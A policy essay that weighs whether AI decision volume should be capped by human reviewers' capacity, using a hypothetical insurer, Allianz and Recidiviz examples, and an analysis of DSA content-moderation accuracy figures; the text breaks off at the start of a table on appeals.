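# Should the volume of AI decisions be capped by the capacity of people to review them?

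## What it means to tie AI volume to human review

A volume cap limits how many decisions an AI system may make in a given period. Insurers, banks, social networks and public agencies use AI systems to settle claims, stop suspicious payments, remove posts and write up interviews, and the systems work faster than any staff could check them. Many of these organisations have promised that people will oversee the results, and some are legally required to ensure it. One way to keep that promise is to tie the cap to review, so that the AI system handles only as many cases as people can check. Reviewers might check every case or a random sample large enough to support a stated limit on errors.

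A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to settle 1,000,000 claims a month. The system reads each claim, decides whether the policy covers it, and pays or refuses. The insurer's 40 reviewers each have 120 productive hours a month and need six minutes to check a claim. Its review capacity, meaning the time reviewers have in a given period to review at the required depth, is therefore 4,800 hours a month, enough to check 48,000 claims. Coverage, the share of decisions that a person reviews, is 4.8%.

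If the insurer had a person review every claim, its review load (the number of decisions that need human review, multiplied by the reviewer time each takes) would be 100,000 hours a month. It would need about 833 reviewers, almost 21 times as many as it has.

The phrase "at the required depth" matters because the insurer could order its 40 reviewers to sign off all the claims. Coverage would formally reach 100%, but each claim would get about 17 seconds. This would be nominal review, which exists on paper but is too fast or too shallow to find errors. Something similar happened in Robodebt, the automated scheme the Australian government used to pursue supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many employees processed debt notices without proper review,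 under internal policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

### When people review, and which decisions

A reviewer can look at a claim before the insurer pays or refuses it, or some time later. The EDPS regards the first option, review before action, as the stage when oversight can matter most, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. But the customer then has to wait for the reviewer as well as the machine.

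Reviewers who work afterwards check decisions that have already taken effect. The insurer can still correct some errors, for instance by paying a customer it wrongly refused, though the customer may have gone without the money for weeks. These reviewers do not have to keep up with the system hour by hour, and they can look for patterns across many claims.

A sampling audit usually takes place after the decisions have been made. Reviewers must draw decisions at random, with known probabilities, so that they can estimate or bound the error rate of all the decisions. The probabilities can differ between groups. For example, the insurer might draw one in ten of its large claims and one in a thousand of its small ones, then weight the results accordingly. If reviewers open only the claims that customers complain about, they will find errors, perhaps many, but they cannot infer from those claims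 how often the system is wrong across the whole million.

Reviewing the same share of claims can therefore serve different purposes. If the insurer's reviewers spend the month on the 48,000 largest claims, they may catch the most expensive mistakes but will learn little about the other 952,000 claims. Reviewing 48,000 random claims would give them a good estimate of the overall error rate, but they would miss most of the expensive mistakes.

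An insurer can decide which claims a person should review by sorting them into risk tiers, which group decisions by how likely, severe and reversible an error would be. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy. It would send people the actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, and those in which the system has low confidence.

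Allianz, the German insurer, already sorts claims in roughly this way. It reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that it fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, and that cases go to human experts when the system is uncertain. In Australia, where it uses AI agents on small claims for spoiled food, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. A mistaken payment on one of these claims costs Allianz a few hundred dollars at most, while the customer bears the loss from a mistaken rejection.

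### Three kinds of cap

Under the strictest rule, a full-review cap, people review every decision. This would limit the invented insurer's AI system to 48,000 claims a month, less than a twentieth of what it now settles. The insurer could raise the cap only by adding reviewer hours or by shortening the review of each claim without making it less thorough.

Allianz applies the rule to its spoiled-food claims, though it has not published a number. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a process in which seven AI agents check details such as the customer's cover, the weather on the day and signs of fraud. One of the agents then writes a summary, and a person decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the final human review. The system can complete no more claims than staff can confirm, so the rule caps volume as long as staff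 take the time to read what they confirm. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, pairs hard caps on daily caseloads with a ban on batch approval, which would stop a hurried reviewer from clearing hundreds of cases with one click.

A high-risk-tier cap is looser. People review every decision in the high-risk tiers, and the AI system may handle the rest without case-by-case review. Suppose 4% of the invented insurer's claims are high-risk because they involve a refusal, a large sum or signs of fraud. Reviewing those 40,000 claims a month takes 4,000 of the 4,800 reviewer hours, so the AI system could grow to 1,200,000 claims a month before reviewers ran out of time. If 8% were high-risk, the cap would be 600,000, and the insurer would already be well over it.

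The cap thus depends heavily on which claims the insurer puts in the high-risk tiers, and an insurer under pressure could raise it by putting fewer there. High-risk claims are also likely to need more than six minutes. At twelve minutes each, the 4% share would also give a cap of 600,000. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, per risk tier and per period. Above that load, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

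Under an audit-based cap, volume may grow only while a sampling audit indicates that errors are within a stated limit. That limit can be a rate or a count, and the choice matters more as volume rises. A rate limit of 0.1% would allow the insurer 1,000 wrongly settled claims a month at its present volume of a million, and 2,000 if volume doubled. A count limit of 100 errors a month would allow one error in 10,000 claims at present, and the system would have to become more accurate as volume grew. The number of claims reviewers must sample depends mainly on how tight the limit is, so an audit-based cap can permit far more volume per reviewer than a full-review cap.

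Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that builds software for prisons and for probation and parole agencies, caps AI volume according to human review, starting with full review and moving towards audit. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the phases for a tool that transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and pulls out the important information.

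| Phase | Human review | Cap on meetings per week |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100%, within two business days | 20 |
| Limited unsupervised | 100%, with automated evaluation in parallel | 50 |
| Capped unsupervised | 10%, including all flagged outputs | 200 |
| General availability | A statistically meaningful sample, with automated evaluation of everything | None |

At the cap of 200 meetings a week, a 10% review covers 20 meetings, the same number as in the supervised phase. The permitted volume has therefore grown tenfold, but people review no more meetings than before. Because the 10% includes every flagged output, it is not a purely random sample, and Recidiviz would overestimate the error rate if it treated it as one.

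The tool must meet stricter error thresholds each time it advances a phase. One threshold covers errors that could lead to the wrong official response, such as a note that a client uses drugs when the client denied it, and another covers errors that only cause hassle or reduce trust. A sustained spike in errors sends the tool back a phase, and Inagaki says Recidiviz has criteria for rolling back even after full release. The last phase has no set number, but growth in it still depends on what reviewers find in the sample.

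### Volume that the deployer chooses and volume that arrives

A cap would limit how many claims the hypothetical insurer gives to its AI system, not how many customers file. Under a full-review cap, the insurer would still have to handle the 952,000 claims a month above the cap by adding claims staff, applying simple fixed rules or making customers wait, and each option has its own errors and drawbacks. Before Allianz introduced AI agents, a spoiled-food claim could take four days or more because its claims teams concentrated on more complex cases after a storm.

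Allianz kept the volume small by giving its AI agents only one type of claim, with a threshold of 500 Australian dollars. But these claims surge after severe weather. An insurer that bases its cap on an average month will reach it in the weeks when customers most want a quick answer.

A patent office cannot choose how many applications it receives. Applications to the Japan Patent Office rose from 30,507 in November 2025 to 82,188 in December, according to JPO's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). More than a fifth of the year's applications arrived that month. The statistics do not include a cause, but Naito notes in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

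The AI system in this case belongs to the applicants, and human examiners make the decisions. A cap limits how much work enters examination in a given period. Naito gives the example of an office that limits its examiners' combined review time to 100 hours a week and carries unfinished work over to the next week. The examiners never have to rush, but if the applications admitted need more than 100 hours a week on average, the backlog keeps growing. Naito therefore adds an allowance of submissions for each verified person, who must spend some of their own time to make each submission beyond it. The main preprint server for physics and computer science uses a blunter limit of two new submissions per author each month.

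If a social network capped the number of moderation decisions its AI could make, users would keep posting at the same rate. More posts would stay up unchecked, unless the network held them until a person could review them.

A deployer that chooses its volume can obey a cap by giving the AI system less to do, but an institution whose volume comes from outside can obey one only by making people wait, charging them in some way or turning them away. Naito limits the argument of *Flow-by-Flow* to this second kind of institution. The argument excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and better-supported reviewers may be able to keep pace.

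### The opposing positions

In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito argues that the volume of AI output must not exceed what people can process when errors would have serious consequences and no mechanical check can establish that the output is correct. People remain legally liable, but their attention is limited, and commercial pressure pushes output past that limit. In Naito's view, reviewers are then blamed for errors they had no real chance to catch.

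Some defenders of automation reply that nominal oversight is acceptable if the AI system makes fewer errors than people do. Naito answers that high-loss work should be judged by the total number of serious failures, which rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

Inagaki accepts that human review "doesn't scale" and that nobody can read every case note forever. Recidiviz gives much of the work to an automated reviewer, an AI system that checks another AI system's output. People still review the flagged cases and a sample of the rest.

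Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that routine approval works at any useful volume. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that people asked to approve actions repeatedly do it well at first but soon get worse at it. Amazon's alternative is to record whom each AI agent is acting for and to hold the person who deployed it responsible for what it does.

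Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI works in AI governance, goes furthest. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), he argues that people cannot supervise systems that make millions of decisions a second, and that auditing a sample of those decisions isn't real oversight either. He proposes that independent AI systems monitor them, while people set the rules and thresholds and are accountable for the outcome.

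## The argument that volume rules out human review

People who want to drop human review usually cite the volume of decisions, but they rely on four different arguments. They may argue that nobody can check every decision, that overloaded reviewers do not really check anything, that the AI system makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, or that waiting for a reviewer does too much harm. Each argument supports a different conclusion, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

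### Nobody can check every decision

Bill Franks put forward an early version in Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (2021). He accepted that a doctor can confirm a cancer diagnosis before surgery and that an adjuster can finalise an insurance payment, because the cases are few enough and there is time. But a self-driving car brakes and steers far too often for anyone to approve each action. Kazim argues along the same lines in SiliconANGLE, where his examples include fraud models that evaluate millions of transactions an hour. Set out in full, the argument runs:

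1. The AI system makes more decisions than people can check one by one.
2. Checking only some of the decisions is worth little.
3. The number of decisions is fixed.
4. Therefore people should stop reviewing decisions.

The first premise is true of the hypothetical insurer. The second is much weaker, because being unable to review every claim doesn't mean the insurer should review none. Its 40 reviewers can still check 48,000 of the million claims, which is enough to cover every high-risk claim if those make up 4% of the total, or to estimate the overall error rate from a random sample.

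Kazim rejects sampled audits on the grounds that AI systems "evolve thousands of times per second". An audit describes the system only as it was when reviewers drew the sample, so his objection has some force against a system that changes constantly. But an insurer that installs a new version of its claims system every few months can draw a new sample each time. Kazim also points out that people cannot stop a failure that unfolds in seconds, such as a flash crash in a financial market, though an automatic halt might. This is a problem of speed, however, and a high volume of decisions need not be made quickly; for example, most of the insurer's million customers can wait an hour.

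Both writers keep a role for people. Franks wants them to monitor the system's overall performance and have a kill switch. Kazim wants organisations to set thresholds beyond which the system must refer a case to a person. Each referred case takes up a reviewer's time, so even under Kazim's design the reviewers' workload will grow with volume unless the system refers a smaller share of its cases.

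The insurer chose to give the system a million claims and could have given it fewer, so the third premise is wrong to treat the volume as fixed. If having too many claims to review excused an organisation from reviewing them, the insurer could escape review by automating more. It would have to check every claim if it automated 40,000 a month, but none if it automated a million.

The premise is more plausible when someone else sets the pace of decisions. Franks imagines a country that is attacked by a swarm of drones and could not defend itself if a person had to approve each shot. The carmaker is in between, because it cannot slow a car's braking decisions but can choose how many cars to put on the road.

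### Overloaded reviewers give false assurance

Brandwine, the Amazon vice-president, compares approving an AI agent's actions with answering alarms in an emergency room. New nurses respond to every alarm. After weeks of false ones their discipline slips, and eventually they miss a real emergency. He calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. The Next Web also reports a warning from IBM that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". The argument has these steps:

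1. Overloaded reviewers approve nearly everything and find few errors.
2. Managers, customers and regulators treat the approvals as real checks.
3. A false assurance is worse than none.
4. Therefore the organisation should remove the review.

There is good evidence that review is often weaker than organisations think. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites a government study in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In that study, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Yet when the ICO looked at recruitment, many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

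Naito uses a simple calculation to explain why managers may not notice. If the system makes *V* decisions with an error rate *p*, and reviewers have a detection rate *d* (the share of actual errors they notice when shown them), the organisation records *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). Suppose 1% of the insurer's million claims are wrong. Reviewers with six minutes a claim and a detection rate of 60% would find 6,000 errors and miss 4,000. If the insurer's 40 reviewers instead signed off everything at 17 seconds a claim, and noticed only 10% of the errors, they would find 1,000 and miss 9,000. Recorded errors would fall by five-sixths, while the number reaching customers would more than double in the same month.

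So the insurer should stop relying on those approvals, but it does not have to stop reviewing. It could reduce the number of claims per reviewer until each claim gets six minutes again, as a volume cap would. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. If review gets worse when an institution cuts the time for it, restoring that time is an obvious remedy to try.

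Reviewers may need more than extra time, and two works that describe how review fails also propose ways to repair it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents hinders oversight and that long use wears down the skills an overseer needs. Users mostly lack the tools for the auditing and double-checking that guidelines call for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to build in support for critical judgement, and organisations to counteract the loss of skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly warns that oversight can become "a signature" once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided. Its remedies include regular practice without the AI system and a requirement that reviewers demonstrate they can override it.

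According to the law firm Burges Salmon, draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) counts human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer sees the decision while it can still change, has the power to alter it, understands the system's limitations and takes the relevant data into account. If an organisation's reviewers don't meet these conditions, the ICO would treat its decisions as solely automated, even if its procedures require human review.

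Amazon itself has added human review in at least one area. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident involving advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon lost orders and revenue, and responded by having senior engineers do extra reviews of changes made with AI. A senior engineer examining a software change is doing something quite different from a person clicking "approve" all day, so this does not refute Brandwine. It suggests that his complaint is about routine approval, and that Amazon still finds review worthwhile when the cases are important enough.

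The argument for removing human review is stronger if an organisation has tried these repairs, measured its reviewers and found that the reviewers still miss most errors, because it is then paying for a check that does not work.

### The AI system makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers

Brandwine says that people "are not terribly consistent", which hints at a more ambitious argument:

1. The AI system makes fewer errors than people do on the same cases.
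2. People who review its decisions will therefore make them worse.
3. Therefore people should not review its decisions.

Support for the first premise often comes from benchmarks. The World Economic Forum notes that human experts correctly answer about 65% of the doctoral-level science questions in a test called GPQA, while the leading AI model in 2026 scored about 94%. Such results show that AI can outperform experts on hard questions. But insurance claims don't come with an answer key as GPQA does, so the insurer would have to find out for itself how often its system is wrong.

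To do that, the insurer needs people, or some other source it trusts, to establish the right answer for a set of claims. Ordinary reviewers are not accurate enough. Suppose the system gets 1% of claims wrong and a reviewer gets 2% wrong, independently. They would disagree on about 3% of claims, and an insurer that counted each disagreement as an AI error would estimate the system's error rate at about three times its true value. If the reviewer saw the system's answer first and tended to go along with it, the insurer would tend to underestimate the rate instead. The insurer could have two people decide each sampled claim without seeing the system's answer, and ask a senior colleague to settle their disagreements. That would be expensive for a million claims but manageable for a sample. An organisation that uses this argument to remove all human checking therefore also loses its evidence for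 the first premise, at least once the system or the claims have changed.

The second premise does not follow from the first. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve its decisions if the two make different mistakes. Review reduces the number of errors when the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than they wrongly overturn correct ones. In a random sample of 48,000 claims, if 1% of the decisions are wrong, there are 480 errors, and reviewers who catch 60% of them would correct 288. If the reviewers also wrongly overturned 1% of the 47,520 correct decisions, they would add 475 errors and leave customers worse off overall. To do more good than harm, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about six correct decisions in a thousand.

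That threshold gets stricter as the system improves. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, the same reviewers could spoil only about six correct decisions in ten thousand without exceeding it. This is a serious argument against letting people overrule a very accurate system in random cases. It is weaker for cases in which the system is unsure or a refusal would do serious harm, where errors are likely to be more common. It does not apply to sampling audits, in which reviewers measure the error rate and need not overrule anything without a second opinion.

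### Fewer errors per case, more errors in total

Naito answers the comparison with human error by counting total failures. In one example, a review agency receives three times as many applications once companies use AI in development. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

The arithmetic is correct, but its importance depends on who would otherwise have decided the extra cases. Suppose the insurer's AI system used to settle 300,000 claims a month with a 2% error rate and now settles 900,000 with a 1% error rate. Its monthly errors have risen from 6,000 to 9,000, the same 50% increase as in Naito's example. But claims staff used to settle the other 600,000 claims. If they got 3% of those wrong, they made 18,000 errors a month, so total errors have fallen from 24,000 to 9,000. The total would have risen only if staff had been wrong on fewer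 than 0.5% of those claims.

Naito's reply works better when the extra cases are new. In the review agency example, nobody would otherwise have filed the additional applications, so the agency adds harmful approvals without replacing anyone's error-prone work. Even there, a count of failures omits the benefit of the good applications that the agency approved. An agency that tolerates only a few catastrophic errors might still refuse to let the count rise, but it should state the benefits it is giving up.

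Naito answers seven objections to limiting flow, including this one. The replies concern institutions that must review whatever the public submits, so some have less force against a deployer that chooses its own volume.

| Objection | Naito's reply | Force for a deployer that chooses its volume |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate AI will make review easier | Some errors remain, and accuracy can increase volume | Depends on whether the deployer lets volume grow |
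| AI can verify AI | Somebody must verify the verifier | Applies in full |
| Institutions can hire more reviewers | Hiring is linear at best, while load can compound | Weak if the deployer holds volume steady |
| Disclosing AI use is enough | Nobody can verify disclosure at scale | Irrelevant, since the deployer knows what its system decided |
| Everyone has a right to full intake | A right to submit is not a right to immediate processing | Partial, since customers still need a timely decision |
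| Rich actors can get round the limit | They pay for the capacity they use | Irrelevant to an internal cap |
| Nominal oversight is acceptable if AI errs less than people | Total failures rise if volume outpaces accuracy | Depends on who would otherwise decide |

The reply about hiring depends on compound growth. If review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which load exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years, because load doubles in that time. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, and halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. This all assumes that growth continues. If the insurer decided to stop at a million claims, hiring would be a complete but expensive answer. Naito finds that fields whose volume grows by no more than 5% a year do not need limits on volume.

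### Waiting for review costs time and money

In June 2021 a British government taskforce chaired by Iain Duncan Smith recommended abolishing Article 22 of the UK's data protection law, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Computer Weekly reports that the taskforce called the requirement "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organisations that wanted to automate routine processes. According to Tech Monitor, if the government found abolition too radical, the taskforce wanted it to permit automated decisions and remove human review of them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since moved some way in that direction. The ICO says organisations may now make such decisions much more freely if they put safeguards in place.

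In cybersecurity, a human in the loop is "just too slow" when AI agents are attacking, according to Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud (quoted in Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). A breach can now take as little as thirty seconds.

The premises are these:

1. A useful decision is worth more the sooner it takes effect.
2. Review delays decisions, and reviewers cost money.
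3. The errors that review would prevent cost less than the delay and the wages.
4. Therefore the organisation should remove review.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is true of some decisions and false of others. Suppose the insurer pays reviewers $60 an hour, so that a six-minute check costs $6. If the AI gets 1% of claims wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they find one error in about every 167 claims, at a cost of $1,000. Leaving aside delay and wrongly overturned decisions, review pays for itself if the average error it catches would have cost more than $1,000. It would therefore lose money on claims for a few hundred dollars but save much more than it costs on claims for $20,000.

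The insurer's own accounts would be misleading about refusals, because the customer bears the loss. Open Rights Group's *Removing the Right to Human Review*, a response to the proposal to abolish Article 22, argues that removing review shifts the burden of checking life-changing decisions from organisations to individuals. Some of the savings the taskforce hoped for would then come from moving work onto people who know less about how the system works.

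The second premise is true only of review before action. An insurer that audits a sample of claims after paying them delays nobody and can choose how much to spend on the audit. DeSouza describes Google's own approach as an AI-led defence "overseen by humans". A network's owners may have no time to approve actions during an attack, but they can still check the next morning what the system blocked and whether it should have.

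### What a cap would cost where removal makes most sense

The case for removing human review is strongest when errors are minor and reversible, the organisation has measured its AI system and found it more accurate than staff, and delay does real harm. Such decisions may be common. Franks gives the example of choosing which offers to show visitors to a website, though delay there harms nobody. The ICO reports that 62% of the uses of automated decision-making in British finance in 2024 were of low materiality.

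Suppose a storm brings the insurer 100,000 claims for emergency accommodation in a month, each worth at most $500. Its AI system pays or refuses each claim within minutes and gets 1% wrong, while claims staff get 2% wrong. The insurer assigns all 40 reviewers to these claims, so a full-review cap would let the system handle 48,000 of them. The reviewers could check 48,000 claims with or without the cap, so the cap would add no review and would only take the other 52,000 claims away from the AI system.

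Whether that helps depends on where those claims go. Without review, the AI system would make 520 errors on them. Claims staff would make 1,040, and if each claim took them 20 minutes, the insurer would need about 144 more staff. The insurer could pay everyone automatically, but if one claim in twenty were invalid, it would make 2,600 wrong payments. It could also make customers wait. If each day without the money costs a displaced family $50, a four-day wait would cost 52,000 families $10.4 million, while 520 errors of up to $500 each would cost at most $260,000. In this case, a full-review cap would cause far more harm than it prevented.

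By the same comparison, a cap is worth having if an unreviewed AI decision is worse than whatever would replace it, including the wait. That could easily be true of a refusal to pay for surgery or for rebuilding a house, where an error can be ruinous and a day's delay usually matters less. A cap can also help indirectly, by giving an organisation that wants to grow a reason to hire reviewers, or by stopping managers from overloading the existing ones.

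Some of the storm example's assumptions could fail. The error rate the insurer measured in an ordinary month may not hold after a storm, when the claims look different. A mistaken refusal is reversible only if somebody notices it, and a family looking for somewhere to sleep may not appeal. The insurer could deal with both problems by letting the AI system immediately pay the claims it approves, sending its proposed refusals to people for review, and auditing a random sample of the payments afterwards. An audit-based cap would then hold back claims only if the sample revealed too many errors.

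The problem is harder for institutions that cannot choose their volume. Naito simulated review systems with assumed rates of growth. With hiring and training alone, 82% of demand exceeded capacity after ten years in the median run. Limiting each person's submissions reduced the excess to 63%, and adding waiting time for unusually long or complex submissions reduced it to 50%. After twenty years, the excess was above 90% under every policy.

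Under hiring and training alone, the excess gets nominal review or none. Under the other two policies, it has to wait or the institution must ration it by quota or lottery. Naito argues that overload rations access in either case, and that people can at least challenge explicit rules. But delay also harms people, and Naito would exempt urgent proceedings such as applications for interim relief in court. By Naito's test, an institution should adopt the design only if the harm avoided by keeping review substantive exceeds the burden on applicants and the cost of running the design. Naito has not estimated those quantities for any field and does not claim that any field passes the test.

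## Content moderation: staff numbers and automated decisions

Social networks have the largest volume of work of any institution that cannot choose how much arrives. Their users post as much as they like, and the networks must decide which posts to remove, restrict or leave up. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, reports that the company's automated systems decide essentially every case within their scope unless the law requires human involvement, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the systems decide them.

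Most of the public evidence exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to publish moderation figures twice a year. Platforms used to choose their own formats, but they have had to use a common template since the reports on the second half of 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), outsiders can now compare platforms more easily.

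### TikTok's moderators and its removals

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Automated systems dealt with 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok said that 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million pieces, 94.1% of them automatically. Social Media Today reports that TikTok then had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 64 more than six months earlier.

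The lower half of this table is calculated from those figures, assuming 130 working days in each half-year and using the 2025 accuracy figure for both 2025 and 2026.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators for the EU | 3,674 | 3,738 |
| Removals | 112 million | 104 million |
| Automated share | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Automated removals | 105 million | 98 million |
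| Wrong automated removals, at 97.6% accuracy | 2.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Automated removals per moderator per working day | 220 | 200 |

An accuracy of 97.6% would meet a 3% limit on the error rate, but at the volume of removals in the second half of 2025, it still implies almost 14,000 wrong removals a day.

Rechecking 220 removals a day is more realistic than the total of 105 million makes it seem. If TikTok's moderators had the same 120 productive hours a month as the hypothetical insurer's reviewers, they could spend about 90 seconds on each automated removal. With the 6,354 moderators TikTok reported in October 2024, they could have spent more than two and a half minutes. That may be enough for a short clip, though probably not for a political joke that depends on local context. TikTok could recheck every automated removal if it were willing to pay for more moderators. It would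 need them because rechecking would leave its existing moderators no time for appeals, users' reports or the seven million removals in which people already take part.

A platform could also have moderators recheck automated decisions afterwards, so that harmful posts would not stay up while they waited for review. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight platforms made in late 2023 and early 2024, and found that automation was associated with faster enforcement, while manual moderation often meant longer delays.

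TikTok would need far more moderators to review the posts it leaves up as well as those it removes. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives a total of 175.3 million videos removed worldwide in the last three months of 2025, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, which implies roughly 35 billion uploads. At 90 seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 2.4 million moderators. A cap that required people to review every removal would be expensive, but extending it to every moderation decision would close the platform to most of its users.

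### What the platforms mean by accuracy

Under the common template, platforms report three measures of automated moderation. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. The table also gives the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. These actions can include restrictions short of removal, which is probably why TikTok's total is so much higher than 112 million.

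| Platform | Own-initiative actions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | EU languages with separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 84% | 94% | 95% | None |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | None |
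| X | 20.9 million | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 million | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | None |

Facebook reports perfect accuracy even though its system misses almost half of the posts that break the rules. Both can be true because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts. That is 502 mistakes, or an accuracy of 99.95%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would conclude that human reviewers had nothing left to find. YouTube's recall is close to zero for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so wide that the company may have calculated the two figures differently.

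TikTok's "97.6%" is the same number as its precision, which describes only removals, so TikTok could score 100% and still leave up any number of videos that break the rules. Recall should measure the share of violations that TikTok catches, but its figure of 93.8% is identical to the automated share of its removals. This could be a coincidence, or TikTok may have calculated recall by dividing automated removals by all removals. In that case, a violation would count as missed only if a moderator later found and removed it.

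The accuracy figure supports the same conclusion. With TikTok's precision and recall, 102.5 million of its 105 million automated removals would be right and 2.5 million wrong, and the system would have missed 6.8 million violations. If the calculation leaves out every post that TikTok rightly left alone, accuracy is 102.5 divided by 111.8, or 91.7%, which is close to the 91.8% that TikTok reports. If TikTok had included those harmless posts, as Facebook seems to have done, the figure would have been close to 100%.

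If this reading is correct, TikTok could raise its recall figure by dismissing moderators. With fewer moderators, TikTok would find fewer of the violations that its software had missed, so the automated share of removals would rise, and the recall figure with it.

TikTok has also changed its definition of accuracy. For September 2023, TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* defined it as the share of appealed videos and ads that the company did not reinstate, which was about 94%. For the last quarter of that year, TikTok used the share of videos and ads for which it had "upheld or maintained" the original decision, which was 98.6%. The new wording seems to count a removal as accurate if nobody appealed, which would explain much of the improvement. The figure then rose to 99.2% for the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), before falling to 97.6% under the common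 template.

The DSA allows all of these definitions. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it requires platforms to disclose indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate, but does not define accuracy or require platforms to declare a target in advance. They describe the usual method as an expert audit of a random sample of decisions. But the auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking, so a mistake in the rulebook would affect both.

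Figures for staff and automation are also hard to compare across platforms. The DSA requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found that they had marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although they took effect almost instantly. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without breaking the number down by language, and X reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

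### Appeals

When a platform reinstates a post after an appeal, it is usually admitting a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues use these admissions to check the accuracy that platforms report. If a platform reverses *R* of its removals, and at most a share *ε* of those reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill or new evidence, then it wrongly removed at least (1 − *ε*)*R* posts. This minimum holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. If few wronged users appeal, the true number of errors is further above it.

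The hypothetical insurer could use the same check. Suppose it has a rate limit of 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million claims, and its customers win 2,000 complaints about one month's decisions. The insurer would know without drawing a sample that it had exceeded its limit, unless at least half of those reversals were made for reasons other than error. If customers won only 200 complaints, the insurer would learn almost nothing, because customers may not have noticed the errors or may have given up.

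TikTok reinstated 8.36 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, equal to 4.8% of the videos it removed. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by its EU accuracy figure. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the reinstatement rate covers the whole world and includes removals by people, and some reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when such a check fails, mismatched populations are the most likely explanation. TikTok could resolve the discrepancy by publishing how many of its EU removals from a given half-year it eventually reversed.

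Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Even if platforms made many of these reversals out of goodwill, they still corrected millions of wrong decisions because users complained.

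Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report*, the Centre reviewed the disputed content in 2,907 cases in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Appeals Centre disagreed |
|---|---|---|
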